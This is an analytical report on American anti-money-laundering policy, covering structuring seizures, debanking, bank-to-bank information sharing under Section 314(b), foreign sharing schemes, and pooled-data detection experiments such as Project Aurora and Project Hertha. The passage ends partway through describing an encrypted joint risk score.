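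In 2016 the IRS wrote to more than 1,800 people who might have had an interest in money it had taken since late 2009. Fort (2018), in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation*, told Congress that the IRS received 464 petitions for its return. The IRS could decide 208 of these itself. It granted 174 and returned all the money in those cases, about $9.9 million. It recommended that the Justice Department grant 194 of the other 256. The auditors had wanted the IRS to return the $17.1 million without waiting for petitions, because owners who had once feared prosecution might not want to contact the government again.

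Congress put the limit into law with the *Taxpayer First Act* of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause to believe that the owner structured the money and that it came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime. The IRS could still take the landscaper's $54,000 of drug money, but it could no longer take the restaurant's balance if the owner had only wanted to avoid filling out forms. Structuring lawful money is still a crime.

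Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, then to 22 in 2015. Structuring accounted for more than 25% of all IRS seizures in 2012 and 0.5% in 2019, according to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*. The institute is a law firm that represented some of the owners, including Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and eventually got her money back. Its figures come from an IRS database that it sued the agency to obtain. Most of the fall came years before the 2019 act, so the IRS's change of policy probably caused it. The act's main effect is to prevent a future IRS chief from reversing that policy.

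### Why banks close accounts

The 2019 act does not help customers whose bank closes their account. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* (December 2025) cites closure after too many SARs as an example of regulation making some customers too expensive to serve.

Under the invented structuring rule described earlier, the restaurant produces 102 alerts in its first year. Suppose the account earns the bank $500 that year and each alert takes $10 of an analyst's time to dismiss. The alerts then cost $1,020, so the bank loses $520 on a customer it believes to be honest. This calculation doesn't include the probability that the owner is a criminal. The bank could fix the rule, but it would have to defend the change to an examiner, whereas closing the account stops the loss at once.

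Banks blame their regulators when law-abiding customers lose services. The Bank Policy Institute argues that banks are free in theory to serve any lawful business, but that examiners strongly influence whom they serve, according to The Financial Brand's *Is There an Epidemic of “Debanking”?*. The Treasury has accepted part of this argument. The law firm Davis Polk quotes Under Secretary Hurley criticising banks for "flooding the system with structuring data on businesses they know are legitimate". FinCEN's October 2025 answers on deposits near $10,000 should reduce the cost of keeping such customers.

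SAR secrecy makes a mistaken account closure hard to correct. An owner who doesn't know which deposits prompted the closure cannot produce the till receipts that would explain them. The regulators' September 2026 statement lets banks explain the conduct behind some closures but doesn't require them to. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that they should have to. This seems right for most customers, though a real launderer would also learn something from the explanation.

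It is hard to say how many people lose accounts this way, because secrecy prevents outsiders from checking which closures followed a SAR. Reason's *How To Recover From Debanking* reports that Bryan Delaney, a New York bar owner who made regular cash deposits, lost his accounts and credit cards in 2023, and that thousands of others have had similar experiences. Thomson Reuters lists money transmitters, crypto exchanges and cannabis businesses that are legal under state law among the groups that often report losing accounts with little explanation. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*, a 2023 Treasury report called many decisions to drop customers "indiscriminate" because banks were judging whole categories of customers rather than the risk each customer posed.

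Recent figures on account closures mix several causes. Berry (2026) reported in June, in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost accounts within a few months, but the experts in that article suspected that banks were responding to immigration policy. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said that nine large banks had dropped customers over their political or religious views, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*. The regulator blamed policies meant to protect the banks' reputations, not their laundering alerts. Anthony, who wrote the Cato study, had reviewed many cases and found little evidence of political or religious discrimination. He concluded that government pressure and regulation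 were the most common cause, according to American Banker's *Cato report says administration misdiagnosed debanking*. The regulator can see bank records that Anthony cannot, but its finding does not show which cause is more common.

Closing an account is also a weak defence against a split scheme. A launderer who loses one account can open another at a different bank, which has no record of the customer and may never learn of the earlier SARs. The honest bar owner may find it harder to switch banks, because a business with customers and staff cannot easily change its name or habits.

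### The difference between asking and punishing

The IRS's mistake was to use the deposit pattern as grounds for taking money when it was only strong enough to justify an inquiry. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged customer is a criminal, *B* the benefit of acting against a criminal, and *H* the harm of acting against an honest customer. Acting is worthwhile on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means:

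*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

An honest owner might spend an hour finding receipts for an inquiry. If exposing a criminal does twenty times as much good as that lost hour does harm, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Seizing the whole balance could bankrupt an honest business. If that does as much harm as seizing a criminal's money does good, *p* has to be above 50%. In the audit, the pattern pointed to a crime other than structuring in 17% of cases, which is enough to justify an inquiry but far below the threshold for a seizure. The values of *B* and *H* are invented, but seizure would be justified at 17% only if taking a criminal's money did at least about five times as much good as taking an honest owner's money did harm.

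A guilty customer may empty the account if investigators ask questions first, and the formula leaves out this risk. Investigators can reduce it by checking tax returns and sales records before they approach the owner. If they must freeze the money, a prompt hearing, which is roughly what the 2019 act requires, limits the harm to honest owners.

A bank has less reason to be careful about closing an account because the customer bears most of *H*. The same would be true of AI companies that suspend users over a pattern of tasks. If those companies shared their suspicions, an honest user could lose several services at once.

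## How banks share suspicions with one another

American banks have been able to warn one another about suspicious customers since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Section 314(b) of the act protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow certain rules, but it doesn't require them to request information or respond to requests. In fiscal 2025, institutions mentioned Section 314(b) in about 65,480 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or 1.4% of the total.

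### The rules of Section 314(b)

The detailed rules are in *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Any institution that must run an anti-money-laundering programme may take part, unless FinCEN has excluded its class. Banks, casinos, money transmitters, insurers and securities brokers qualify, but AI companies do not. An association may also take part if all its members are eligible.

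A participant registers by sending FinCEN a notice, which is valid for one year. Before sharing anything, it must take reasonable steps to check that the recipient has registered too, by looking at FinCEN's list or asking the recipient.

The recipient may use the information to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to comply with its other Bank Secrecy Act duties, or to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction. It may not use it to choose whom to offer a mortgage. It must also keep the information secure and confidential. The procedures that banks already have under federal privacy law meet this requirement.

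In return, the law protects a bank from liability to the person named, both for sharing the information and for not telling that person about it. A bank can lose this protection by breaking the rules, for example by letting its registration lapse.

A bank does not need proof of a crime before it shares information. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) required only a reasonable basis to believe that the information related to possible money laundering or terrorism. The bank did not have to trace criminal proceeds or conclude that the activity was suspicious. FinCEN replaced the fact sheet in June 2026, but the regulation still refers to activities that a bank "suspects may involve" these crimes. A bank that shared the records of all its customers would probably fall outside the protection, because it does not suspect most of them of anything.

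The ban on revealing a SAR still applies, except between banks that are preparing or have filed a joint one.

### One request between two banks

Suppose the dealer's five helpers each wire $17,500 to a company that fits kitchens on the Friday after they each made two deposits of $9,000, and keep the remaining $500 as a fee. One helper, a student, has an account at Bank A, and the company has its account at Bank B.

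Bank A sees a student deposit $18,000 and pay a kitchen company, possibly for a new kitchen. Bank B sees the company receive five payments of the same size, which could be customers' deposits on kitchens. Neither bank's software produces an alert, but an employee at Bank A notices that the student reads the company's name from a text message and cannot say what he is buying. A request could then go as follows.

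1. Bank A finds Bank B on FinCEN's list of registered institutions.
2. Bank A sends the student's name and the dates and amounts of his deposits and wire. It asks what the company does and whether other people have made similar payments.
3. Bank B checks that Bank A is registered. It could ignore the request, but it reviews the account and finds that the company has never paid a supplier and has already sent $85,000 abroad.
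4. Bank B tells Bank A about the five payments and the transfer abroad, and names the four other banks that sent money.
5. Either bank can ask those four, if they are registered, whether their customers also deposited cash earlier in the week.
6. Banks A and B each now have reason to suspect laundering, so they must report it. They can file separate SARs or a joint one.

Bank A on its own could have reported only a student's odd purchase. A joint report would be much more useful to an investigator, because its narrative could describe both the cash going into the student's account and the money leaving the company's.

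FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* reports that most SARs mentioning Section 314(b) come from exchanges like this one. The filer has usually either asked another bank for information during an investigation, or received such a request and then found something suspicious in its own records.

The exchange can also clear an honest customer. If Bank B had found supplier invoices and photographs of finished kitchens, Bank A could have dropped the matter. FinCEN's 2020 fact sheet lists this as a benefit of the programme.

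But the request depended on luck. If the student had prepared a better story, Bank A would have had no suspicion to share. Bank A also knew whom to ask only because of the wire. If the helpers had left the cash in their accounts for a month, an uneasy employee at Bank A would have had no reason to contact any of the other four banks rather than thousands of others.

### When investigators ask every bank

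Under Section 314(a) of the same act, investigators do not have to choose which institutions to ask. An investigator with credible evidence against a person sends the name to FinCEN, which passes it on to thousands of institutions. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Regulations to encourage cooperation*, each institution must check for a current account, an account held in the past 12 months and any transaction in the past six months. It must report any match by the deadline in the request and keep the request secret.

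| | Section 314(a) | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | An investigator, through FinCEN | A bank or other registered institution |
| What is needed first | Credible evidence against a named person | A suspicion |
| Who receives the question | Thousands of institutions | Usually one institution |
| Duty to answer | Yes, if there is a match | No |
| Institutions taking part, fiscal 2025 | 13,887 | over 7,200 |

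FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, investigators from 114 agencies made 1,065 of these requests about 6,883 people and businesses and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine matches per name. If every institution checked every name, the average institution found a match about once in 1,500 checks, or fewer than five times a year. In fiscal 2023, investigators made 588 requests about 4,606 subjects, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024).

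The positive responses don't show how many people turned out to be guilty. But 14 of the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards involved Section 314(a) searches, which is some evidence that the searches help.

This method works well against the launderer who deposits cash at three banks in his own name, because a single request finds all three. It is slower against the dealer's helpers. If police arrest the student, a search for his name finds only his accounts. To identify the other four helpers, police would have to obtain his bank records, notice the kitchen company, and get its records too. If nobody has been arrested, investigators have no name to search for.

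### The June 2026 fact sheet

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued a new fact sheet on Section 314(b), mainly to settle whether banks could use it to share suspicions of fraud. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the act and the regulation mention only terrorism and money laundering. FinCEN relies on the definition of money laundering, which covers transactions involving the proceeds of listed crimes, including many kinds of fraud. A bank that suspects fraud may therefore also suspect laundering.

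FinCEN's page *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* now says that the information banks share "may include information about fraud and other specified unlawful activities". A bank does not have to identify any proceeds first. If it had to trace stolen money before sharing, it might lose the chance to stop it.

It is also the weakest part of the legal argument. Suppose a fraudster tries to log in to a pensioner's account and fails. There are no proceeds to launder, so a court might decide that the bank was sharing information only about attempted fraud. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the regulator of national banks, said that "the safe harbor has never been tested judicially". A later administration could also rewrite the fact sheet, and the Bank Policy Institute wants Congress to make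 the protection explicit.

The fact sheet confirms that banks may share information while the activity is still happening. *Beyond AML*, by the law firm Sidley, lists many kinds of data that the fact sheet allows banks to share, including device identification numbers, alerts from monitoring software and decisions to close accounts. The U.S. Department of the Treasury adds signs such as several accounts with similar identifying details, or a new payee followed by a large transfer. If all five of the dealer's helpers had opened their accounts online from the dealer's laptop, the device number would link them even though their names and deposits did not.

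A bank may also share information that has no known connection to the recipient's customers, accounts or transactions. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) traces this to the rule that lets banks use shared information when deciding whether to open an account. Bank A could therefore send the student's device number to every registered bank, without guessing which ones his associates use. A recipient could add the number to its monitoring software, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

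This may be the most important part of the fact sheet for split schemes, but wider sharing would also spread mistakes. In fiscal 2025, 65,480 SARs cited Section 314(b). If each had led a bank to send one name to every participant, banks would have circulated more than nine times as many names as investigators did under Section 314(a), and no investigator would have vouched for the evidence. The restaurant owner whose account one bank closed over too many alerts might be unable to open another anywhere. The regulation does not require a bank to tell the owner that it shared the name, or to send the other banks a correction if it later finds the till receipts.

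Some of the fact sheet repeats the 2020 version, which already listed fraud among the crimes whose proceeds people launder and allowed banks to share video footage, IP addresses and information about attempted transactions. Stipano called the update "largely consistent" with FinCEN's earlier position. Its main effect may be to reassure cautious lawyers, which could still lead to much more sharing if caution was what stopped banks.

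The protection from lawsuits mostly covers sharing within the United States. A bank may send the information to a foreign affiliate for the permitted purposes, but it is protected only if that affiliate is itself subject to the American anti-money-laundering programme rules. This makes money sent to a foreign bank, like the kitchen company's $85,000, harder to follow.

### How often banks use Section 314(b)

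FinCEN measures use by counting the SARs that mention Section 314(b) in their narratives.

| Period | Registered institutions | Institutions whose SARs cited 314(b) | SARs citing 314(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not given | 1,033 | 14,997 |
| 2019 | over 7,000 | 1,236 | 15,861 |
| 2020 | over 7,000 | 1,523 | 17,384 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 7,790 | about 1,300 | over 26,400 |
| Fiscal 2024 | over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 |
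| Fiscal 2025 | over 7,200 | over 1,690 | over 65,480 |

Annual reviews by FinCEN (2024) and FinCEN (2025) show a recent rise in citations. Citations appeared in about 0.6% of all SARs in both 2019 and fiscal 2023, then rose to 1.4% in two years. The rise came before the new fact sheet, so the fact sheet could not have caused it.

The increase in SARs citing Section 314(b) came mainly from more reports per institution. The average number per citing institution rose from 11 in fiscal 2020 to 39 in fiscal 2025, while the number of citing institutions grew by only about 11%. A small group of banks seems to be using the programme heavily, although part of the increase may come from banks mentioning it more often in their reports. More than three-quarters of registered institutions did not cite it at all in fiscal 2025.

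About half of institutions take part, measured against the 13,887 that receive Section 314(a) requests. Money Laundering News instead compares the number of registered institutions with the hundreds of thousands of businesses that can file reports with FinCEN, which makes participation look tiny. The 314(a) group is a better comparison because many of the other filers would have little to share.

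Of the 17,384 SARs that cited Section 314(b) in 2020, 14,829 mentioned money laundering, 3,222 fraud and 2,417 structuring (a SAR can fall into several categories). Among the money-laundering reports, 2,386 mentioned two or more people working together. Structuring appeared in 14% of the SARs that cited Section 314(b), compared with roughly a quarter of all SARs in fiscal 2025. Banks may seldom ask one another about structuring because a bank that suspects it can already see the whole pattern in its own records. When the pattern is visible only across several banks' records, no single bank sees anything suspicious to ask about.

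Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, reports that by FinCEN's count most of the information shared now concerns fraud, and less than half concerns money laundering or terrorist financing. Fraud's apparent dominance may reflect a real change since 2020 or a different way of counting.

### Why most SARs involve no sharing

A bank gains little from asking another bank about a launderer. Bank A can meet its reporting duty just by filing a SAR on the student. A request to Bank B takes more of an analyst's time and doesn't protect Bank A from any additional fine. It mainly benefits an investigator who may read the combined report years later.

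Fraud is different because banks and their customers lose money to it. If a fraudster has just moved a pensioner's savings to Bank B, a quick call there might get them back. This difference in incentives probably explains much of the shift towards fraud.

The recipient has a further reason not to register, because registering makes questions from other banks more likely and answering them can increase its exposure to fines. Before the request, Bank B might have had no reason to suspect the kitchen company. Afterwards it has Bank A's information on file, and it must file a SAR if that information gives it reason to suspect laundering. If it reviews the account badly and misses the scheme, a regulator can cite the request as evidence that the bank was warned.

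McDermott says that institutions have hesitated to share information about fraud because they were unsure about the programme's scope and about confidentiality. Stipano adds that a customer can always sue for wrongful disclosure, even if the bank eventually wins. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that banks were also unsure which types of data they could share. The new fact sheet should help with the uncertainty about scope, confidentiality and data types, but not with the risk of a lawsuit.

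Supervisors may now provide the missing incentive to share. On July 9, 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, sent banks a letter about the fact sheet. Sidley expects that examiners may start asking whether a bank's sharing policies are too narrow. But if examiners judge banks by how many requests they send, banks could send pointless ones to protect themselves, just as they file pointless SARs.

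Even if every bank registered, answered promptly and had no fear of lawsuits, one of them would still have to become suspicious first. The programme therefore helps most when a launderer has made a mistake that leads one bank to another.

### What the count misses

The 1.4% figure is a poor measure of how much banks share. FinCEN encourages banks to mention Section 314(b) in a SAR but doesn't require it, so the figure misses some reports that benefited from sharing. It also leaves out exchanges that cleared a customer or led a bank to refuse an account without filing a SAR. A bank that answered 500 requests and found nothing reportable in its own records would not appear in the count.

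The count of SARs that cite information sharing can also overstate how much sharing takes place. If Banks A and B file separately on the student and the kitchen company, one exchange produces two SARs. The count also includes cases in which the other bank never replied. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights*, which covers 2019, describes a common situation in which a bank sent a request, got no response and filed on the basis of its own assessment.

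FinCEN could learn much more by collecting the number of requests, the share answered, the response times and how often an answer changed a bank's decision about filing a suspicious activity report. Without these figures, a bank that sends many generic requests looks more active than one that sends a single well-chosen request.

There is little evidence about outcomes either. Investigators' nominations for FinCEN's law enforcement awards included 13 SARs that mentioned Section 314(b) in 2020 and eight in 2021. In all 21, the bank had received useful information from at least one other institution. These successes include cases of drug trafficking and trade-based laundering, but they are too few to show how often sharing leads to a conviction.

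### Sharing before anyone is suspicious

Banks in other countries have tried sharing earlier or more systematically. In 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their combined payment data for patterns that spanned more than one bank. The banks replaced customers' names with codes before sending the data. Software then sent alerts to the banks concerned, which investigated them and decided whether to report.

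This design does not require any bank to become suspicious first. In the kitchen example, software with access to all six banks' records could connect five cash deposits of $9,000 on Monday, five more on Thursday and five wires to the same company on Friday, even if no employee noticed a student reading from his phone.

The drawback is that nearly all the data is about honest people. The European Union decided against sharing on this scale when it adopted its new anti-money-laundering regulation in 2024, and the Dutch banks began winding down the project that year.

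Article 75 of the regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks form partnerships to share information, but mainly about higher-risk customers. A supervisor must check a partnership before it starts. A bank must also assess the information it receives before acting on it against a customer, which gives the restaurant owner some protection that the American rules do not.

The restriction protects most customers' privacy, but it would probably also exclude the dealer's helpers, who look low-risk. The kitchen company might be included, since it is new and sends its money abroad within days. Banks could then trace the helpers through the company, if they had records of its payments. Banks might reduce the conflict between privacy and detection by using techniques that search their combined data without revealing it to one another, though the law would still have to permit the search.

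Singapore's COSMIC platform lies between the American and Dutch designs. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may ask another about a customer whose red flags cross a set threshold. At a higher threshold, the bank can send information without being asked. It can also put a customer on a shared watchlist when the risk is serious enough for the bank to end the relationship.

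Thresholds give banks a common standard for how much evidence justifies telling others about a customer, which Section 314(b) mostly leaves to each bank. The decision to share then depends less on how cautious a bank's lawyers are. But the kitchen company would have to show enough red flags at Bank B alone, where it looks fairly normal. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many real kitchen companies.

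| Design | What banks share | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b) | Facts about a suspected person or activity | After a bank becomes suspicious | Each bank |
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands | Coded payment records | Before any suspicion | The banks that set it up |
| Article 75 partnerships | Mainly data on higher-risk customers | After a bank identifies a higher risk | Banks, after a supervisor's check |
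| COSMIC | Details of customers with enough red flags | After the customer crosses a threshold | Banks, within limits set by the regulator |

In 2024 seven banks in Britain began giving the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime, data on accounts that showed several signs of criminal activity. Staff from the banks and the agency analyse the data together. The agency can compare the accounts with its own intelligence, so a weak pattern in the bank data may become meaningful if one of the people involved is already a suspect. However, the banks choose which accounts to send, and they probably wouldn't include those of five helpers with two unremarkable deposits each.

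## How much pooled data improves detection

Two deposits of $9,000 are weak evidence against a bank customer. Pooling data can help because many pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong case. But the pieces have to belong to the same plan, and they can't all have the same innocent explanation.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one group of customers in 1,000 is running a split scheme. Each piece of evidence, such as a cash deposit just below the reporting threshold, is twice as likely if the group is guilty as if it is innocent. The starting odds of guilt are 1 to 999, and by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each piece doubles them:

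odds after *n* pieces = (1/999) × 2ⁿ

| Pieces of evidence | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |

The drug dealer's helpers use five banks. Each bank holds two of the ten pieces of evidence, so it arrives at a probability of 0.4% and has no good reason to act. Someone who held all ten would arrive at 51%, which easily justifies an inquiry.

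This multiplication is valid only if the pieces are independent, meaning that one innocent deposit doesn't make the next one more likely. A restaurant that deposits $8,500 in takings on Monday will probably deposit a similar amount on Thursday. Its tenth deposit adds almost no evidence to the first, so the probability of guilt should stay close to 0.2%. If ten related deposits are worth only three independent ones, the probability is 0.8%, but software that treats all ten as independent would report 51%.

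### Finding the pieces that belong together

The calculation also assumes that someone knows which ten pieces belong together. A pooled database of 1,000 deposits has no such labels, and the number of possible groups of ten is enormous:

1000! / (10! × 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³

If exactly one of these groups is the dealer's, the odds that a randomly chosen group is the right one are about 1 to 2.6 × 10²³. Ten pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds would raise them only to about 1 to 2.6 × 10²⁰. To reach even odds, each of the ten pieces would have to be about 220 times as likely if the group were guilty as if it were innocent.

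Chance also produces a huge number of false schemes. If all 1,000 deposits are honest and 10% happen to be just below the threshold, those 100 deposits can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Every deposit in every group matches the red flag.

Details that accounts have in common make the search manageable. If the database records the device that opened each account, software can sort the deposits by device, which gives at most 1,000 groups to check. If the dealer opened all five accounts on one laptop, one of those groups contains all of the dealer's deposits. Names, phone numbers and payees can link deposits in the same way.

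Honest customers share these details too, and a careful launderer can give each helper a separate phone. Payment links are harder to avoid, because the dealer usually has to gather the money again before spending it. In the earlier example, software can start from the kitchen company that all five helpers paid, list everyone who paid it and look up their recent deposits.

### Fan-ins, cycles and other shapes

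Software often searches for such links by treating payments as a network, in which each account is a node and each payment is an edge pointing from payer to recipient. Laundering schemes tend to form a few recognisable shapes in this network, but ordinary payments do too.

| Shape | What happens | An innocent equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Many accounts pay one | Customers pay a kitchen fitter |
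| Fan-out | One account pays many | An employer pays wages |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays many, which all pay another | A parent sends money to three children, who pay the same university |
| Gather-scatter | Many accounts pay one, which pays many others | A sports club collects fees and pays its coaches |
| Cycle | Money passes through several accounts and returns to the first | Friends settle shared bills |

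The shape alone is therefore weak evidence, so software has to combine it with the amounts, the timing and what the bank knows about the customers. The helpers' wires form a fan-in at the kitchen company's account at Bank B.

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that can use this structure. It represents each account by a list of numbers. In each round, it updates each account's numbers using the account's payments and the numbers of the accounts that sent or received them. After one round, the kitchen company's numbers reflect five equal payments from accounts that had just received cash. After two rounds, the numbers of the foreign account that received the company's $85,000 also reflect those cash deposits. The model turns the final numbers into a risk score, and training adjusts the calculation until the scores fit known examples. In the simplest version, one computer must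 have the records of every bank involved.

### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested pooling on artificial data in 2023. Its *Project Aurora* simulated two months of transactions among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers added smurfing and a second kind of laundering, which moved money through layers of accounts that widened and then narrowed to a single endpoint.

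The researchers compared a set of rules with four machine-learning models, including a graph neural network. They ran each method on one institution's records, then on a whole country's, then on those of all six countries. In a further experiment, they protected the data with encryption and random noise, and tried federated learning, in which institutions train a model together without sharing their records.

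| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false positives than rules at single institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each institution alone | up to 25% | |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | more than 50% | about 40% |
| National pools, protected data | about 60% | roughly 75% to 80% |
| Cross-border pool, protected data | about 75% | about 80% |

BIS reports that pooling finds up to three times as many launderers with up to 80% fewer false positives. Both figures compare the last row with the first, so they combine the effect of pooling with the effect of replacing rules with machine learning. Machine learning more than doubled the share of launderers caught without any pooling. Pooling then raised that share from a little over 50% to about 75%, a relative increase of at most 50%. Without the privacy protections, the best model found about 80%.

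Pooling seems to have done more to reduce false positives. For every 100 under the old rules, machine learning at single institutions left about 60, and the cross-border pool left about 20.

Federated learning on its own gave mixed results. BIS says in one place that it caught slightly under 70% of launderers, but in another that it found twice as many as rules did, which would be about 50%. Federated learning also reduced false positives by only 40%, no more than machine learning at single institutions. The institutions shared what their models had learned but not their transactions, so each could still analyse only its own part of a network, which is a serious weakness against split schemes.

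### Project Hertha

A second project measured how much a payment system's operator could improve detection when banks already use machine learning. The operator runs the infrastructure that carries payments between banks, so it can follow money from one to another, but it knows much less than a bank about each customer.

BIS's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (2025) reports the results of Project Hertha, which BIS ran with the Bank of England. The researchers built a year of artificial data for 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks, with 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were illicit.

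Each bank had all the data on its own customers, including their cash transactions. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment in its system, plus coded identifiers for the sender and recipient. Every method had to flag 1% of accounts, so a higher catch rate always meant fewer false alarms.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together | Gain over banks alone |
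|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The 12% gain is a rise of five percentage points. In every million accounts, 10,000 are illicit. Banks working alone would find about 4,400 of them and wrongly flag 5,600 honest accounts, while banks using the operator's scores would find 4,900 and wrongly flag 5,100. The improvement is modest but real, considering how little information the operator had.

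The gain was larger on new types of scheme, which is encouraging because launderers change their methods. To measure it, the researchers left three of the ten types out of the training data. A newer deep-learning model also more than doubled the operator's accuracy on these three types when the operator worked alone.

The operator's scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, and they doubled accuracy for some types of scheme. They helped less when a scheme used few accounts or mixed cash with different kinds of payment. The dealer's plan has features of both groups. The operator would have a record of the five wires to the kitchen company, but not of the cash deposits.

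Banks did worse than before when they replaced their own scores with the operator's. Taking the higher of the two scores worked better, but the best results came from adding the operator's score to each bank's own model, which could use past cases to learn when that score was reliable.

### Why the gains differ so much

Aurora's "three times" and Hertha's 12% are not conflicting estimates of the same effect.

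| | Aurora | Hertha |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Rules at each institution | Machine learning at each bank |
| What the researchers added | Machine learning and pooled records | A risk score from the payment system |
| Schemes | Smurfing and complex layering | Ten types, including one with no network pattern |
| Reach | Six countries | One country |
| Catch rate before and after | up to 25%, then about 75% | 44%, then 49% |

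The starting point probably explains much of the difference, since Aurora's gain includes the benefit of replacing rules. The rest may be partly because Aurora's schemes all ran through networks of accounts, which suits pooled analysis, and because its researchers combined protected transaction records from every institution rather than adding one score.

A bank that still relies on simple rules could therefore improve a lot, but it could get much of that improvement by buying better software. A bank that already has good software should expect an operator's score to produce something closer to Hertha's result. It might gain more from pooling full records, but that would expose far more information about honest customers.

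### What artificial data cannot show

Researchers use artificial data because banks can't publish their customers' records and nobody has a complete list of real launderers. In artificial data, the researchers know exactly which accounts are laundering money, so they can measure what share of them a model catches. But they also had to invent the laundering patterns, and a model may do well simply because it learns those patterns.

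Both projects made the task easier in some ways. Every institution in Aurora recorded its data in the same format, with nothing missing, and no laundering event lasted more than 14 days. Real banks may write one person's name in two ways, and real laundering can last a month. Hertha had no business accounts, so the kitchen company could not have appeared in it. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) adds that real institutions probably differ from one another much more than those in its artificial data, since they have different customers, rules and attitudes to risk.

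Precision also depends on the share of accounts that are illicit. Hertha's share is 1%, ten times that in the earlier example of a bank with a million accounts. If Hertha's share were 0.1%, and the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the precision of its combined method would fall from 49% to about 9%.

Most importantly, the invented launderers never adapt to detection. If real banks began to search for fan-ins, the dealer could have the helpers pay five different companies instead of one. A test with fixed schemes cannot measure how much of the gain would remain after launderers changed their methods.

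*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) recommends treating any result on artificial data, including its own, as evidence about a method rather than a forecast of how well it would work in production. That seems right for Aurora and Hertha too. Both are decent evidence that links between banks contain useful information, but only weak evidence about how many real launderers pooled data would catch. BIS has begun a second phase of Aurora that aims to run real-world trials, though in July 2025 it was still asking for case studies.

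### A joint risk score without shared records

The simplest way to pool records is to copy them into one database, but this would expose millions of honest customers' records to misuse or theft. Secure multi-party computation lets parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another their records. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a financial intelligence unit that wants to know which banks serve the people on its watchlist. The calculation can find the matches without revealing the full watchlist to the banks or their full customer lists to the unit.

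The same approach can produce a risk score that follows money between banks. One version comes from *Privacy-preserving Anti-Money Laundering using Secure Multi-Party Computation*, by van Egmond, Dunning and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research institute TNO and the banks ABN AMRO and Rabobank. Every account starts with a score between 0 and 1. In their test this was the share of the account's incoming money that arrived as cash. In each round, an account's score moves towards the average score of the accounts that paid it, with larger payments counting for more:

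*r*ⱼ(new) = (1 − *δ*) *r*ⱼ + *δ* × (Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢ) / *T*ⱼ

Here *r*ⱼ is the score of account *j*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the amount that account *i* paid it, and *T*ⱼ is the total it received from other accounts. The weight *δ* sets how strongly the payers influence the score. In the *k*-th round, *δ* equals *a*/*k*ᵇ. The settings that worked best were *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8, which give a weight of 0.3 in the first round and about 0.17 in the second.

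In the kitchen example, all the helpers' money arrived as cash, so each helper has a score of 1. We assume their scores stay at 1 because they receive no payments from other accounts. The kitchen company received no cash and starts at 0. Its score rises to 0.3 after the first round and about 0.42 after the second. A real kitchen company whose customers average 0.05 would reach only about 0.02. The score of the foreign account that received the $85,000 would also rise slightly above 0 in the second round if its bank took part.

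A high score is only a reason to look more closely, because a wholesaler that sells vegetables to five cash-only restaurants would also score 0.42.

To calculate the company's score, Bank B needs the helpers' scores, which their own banks hold. The banks can provide them in encrypted form:

1. The banks jointly create a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a number, and a secret key that they divide among themselves. Nobody can decrypt a score unless enough banks cooperate.
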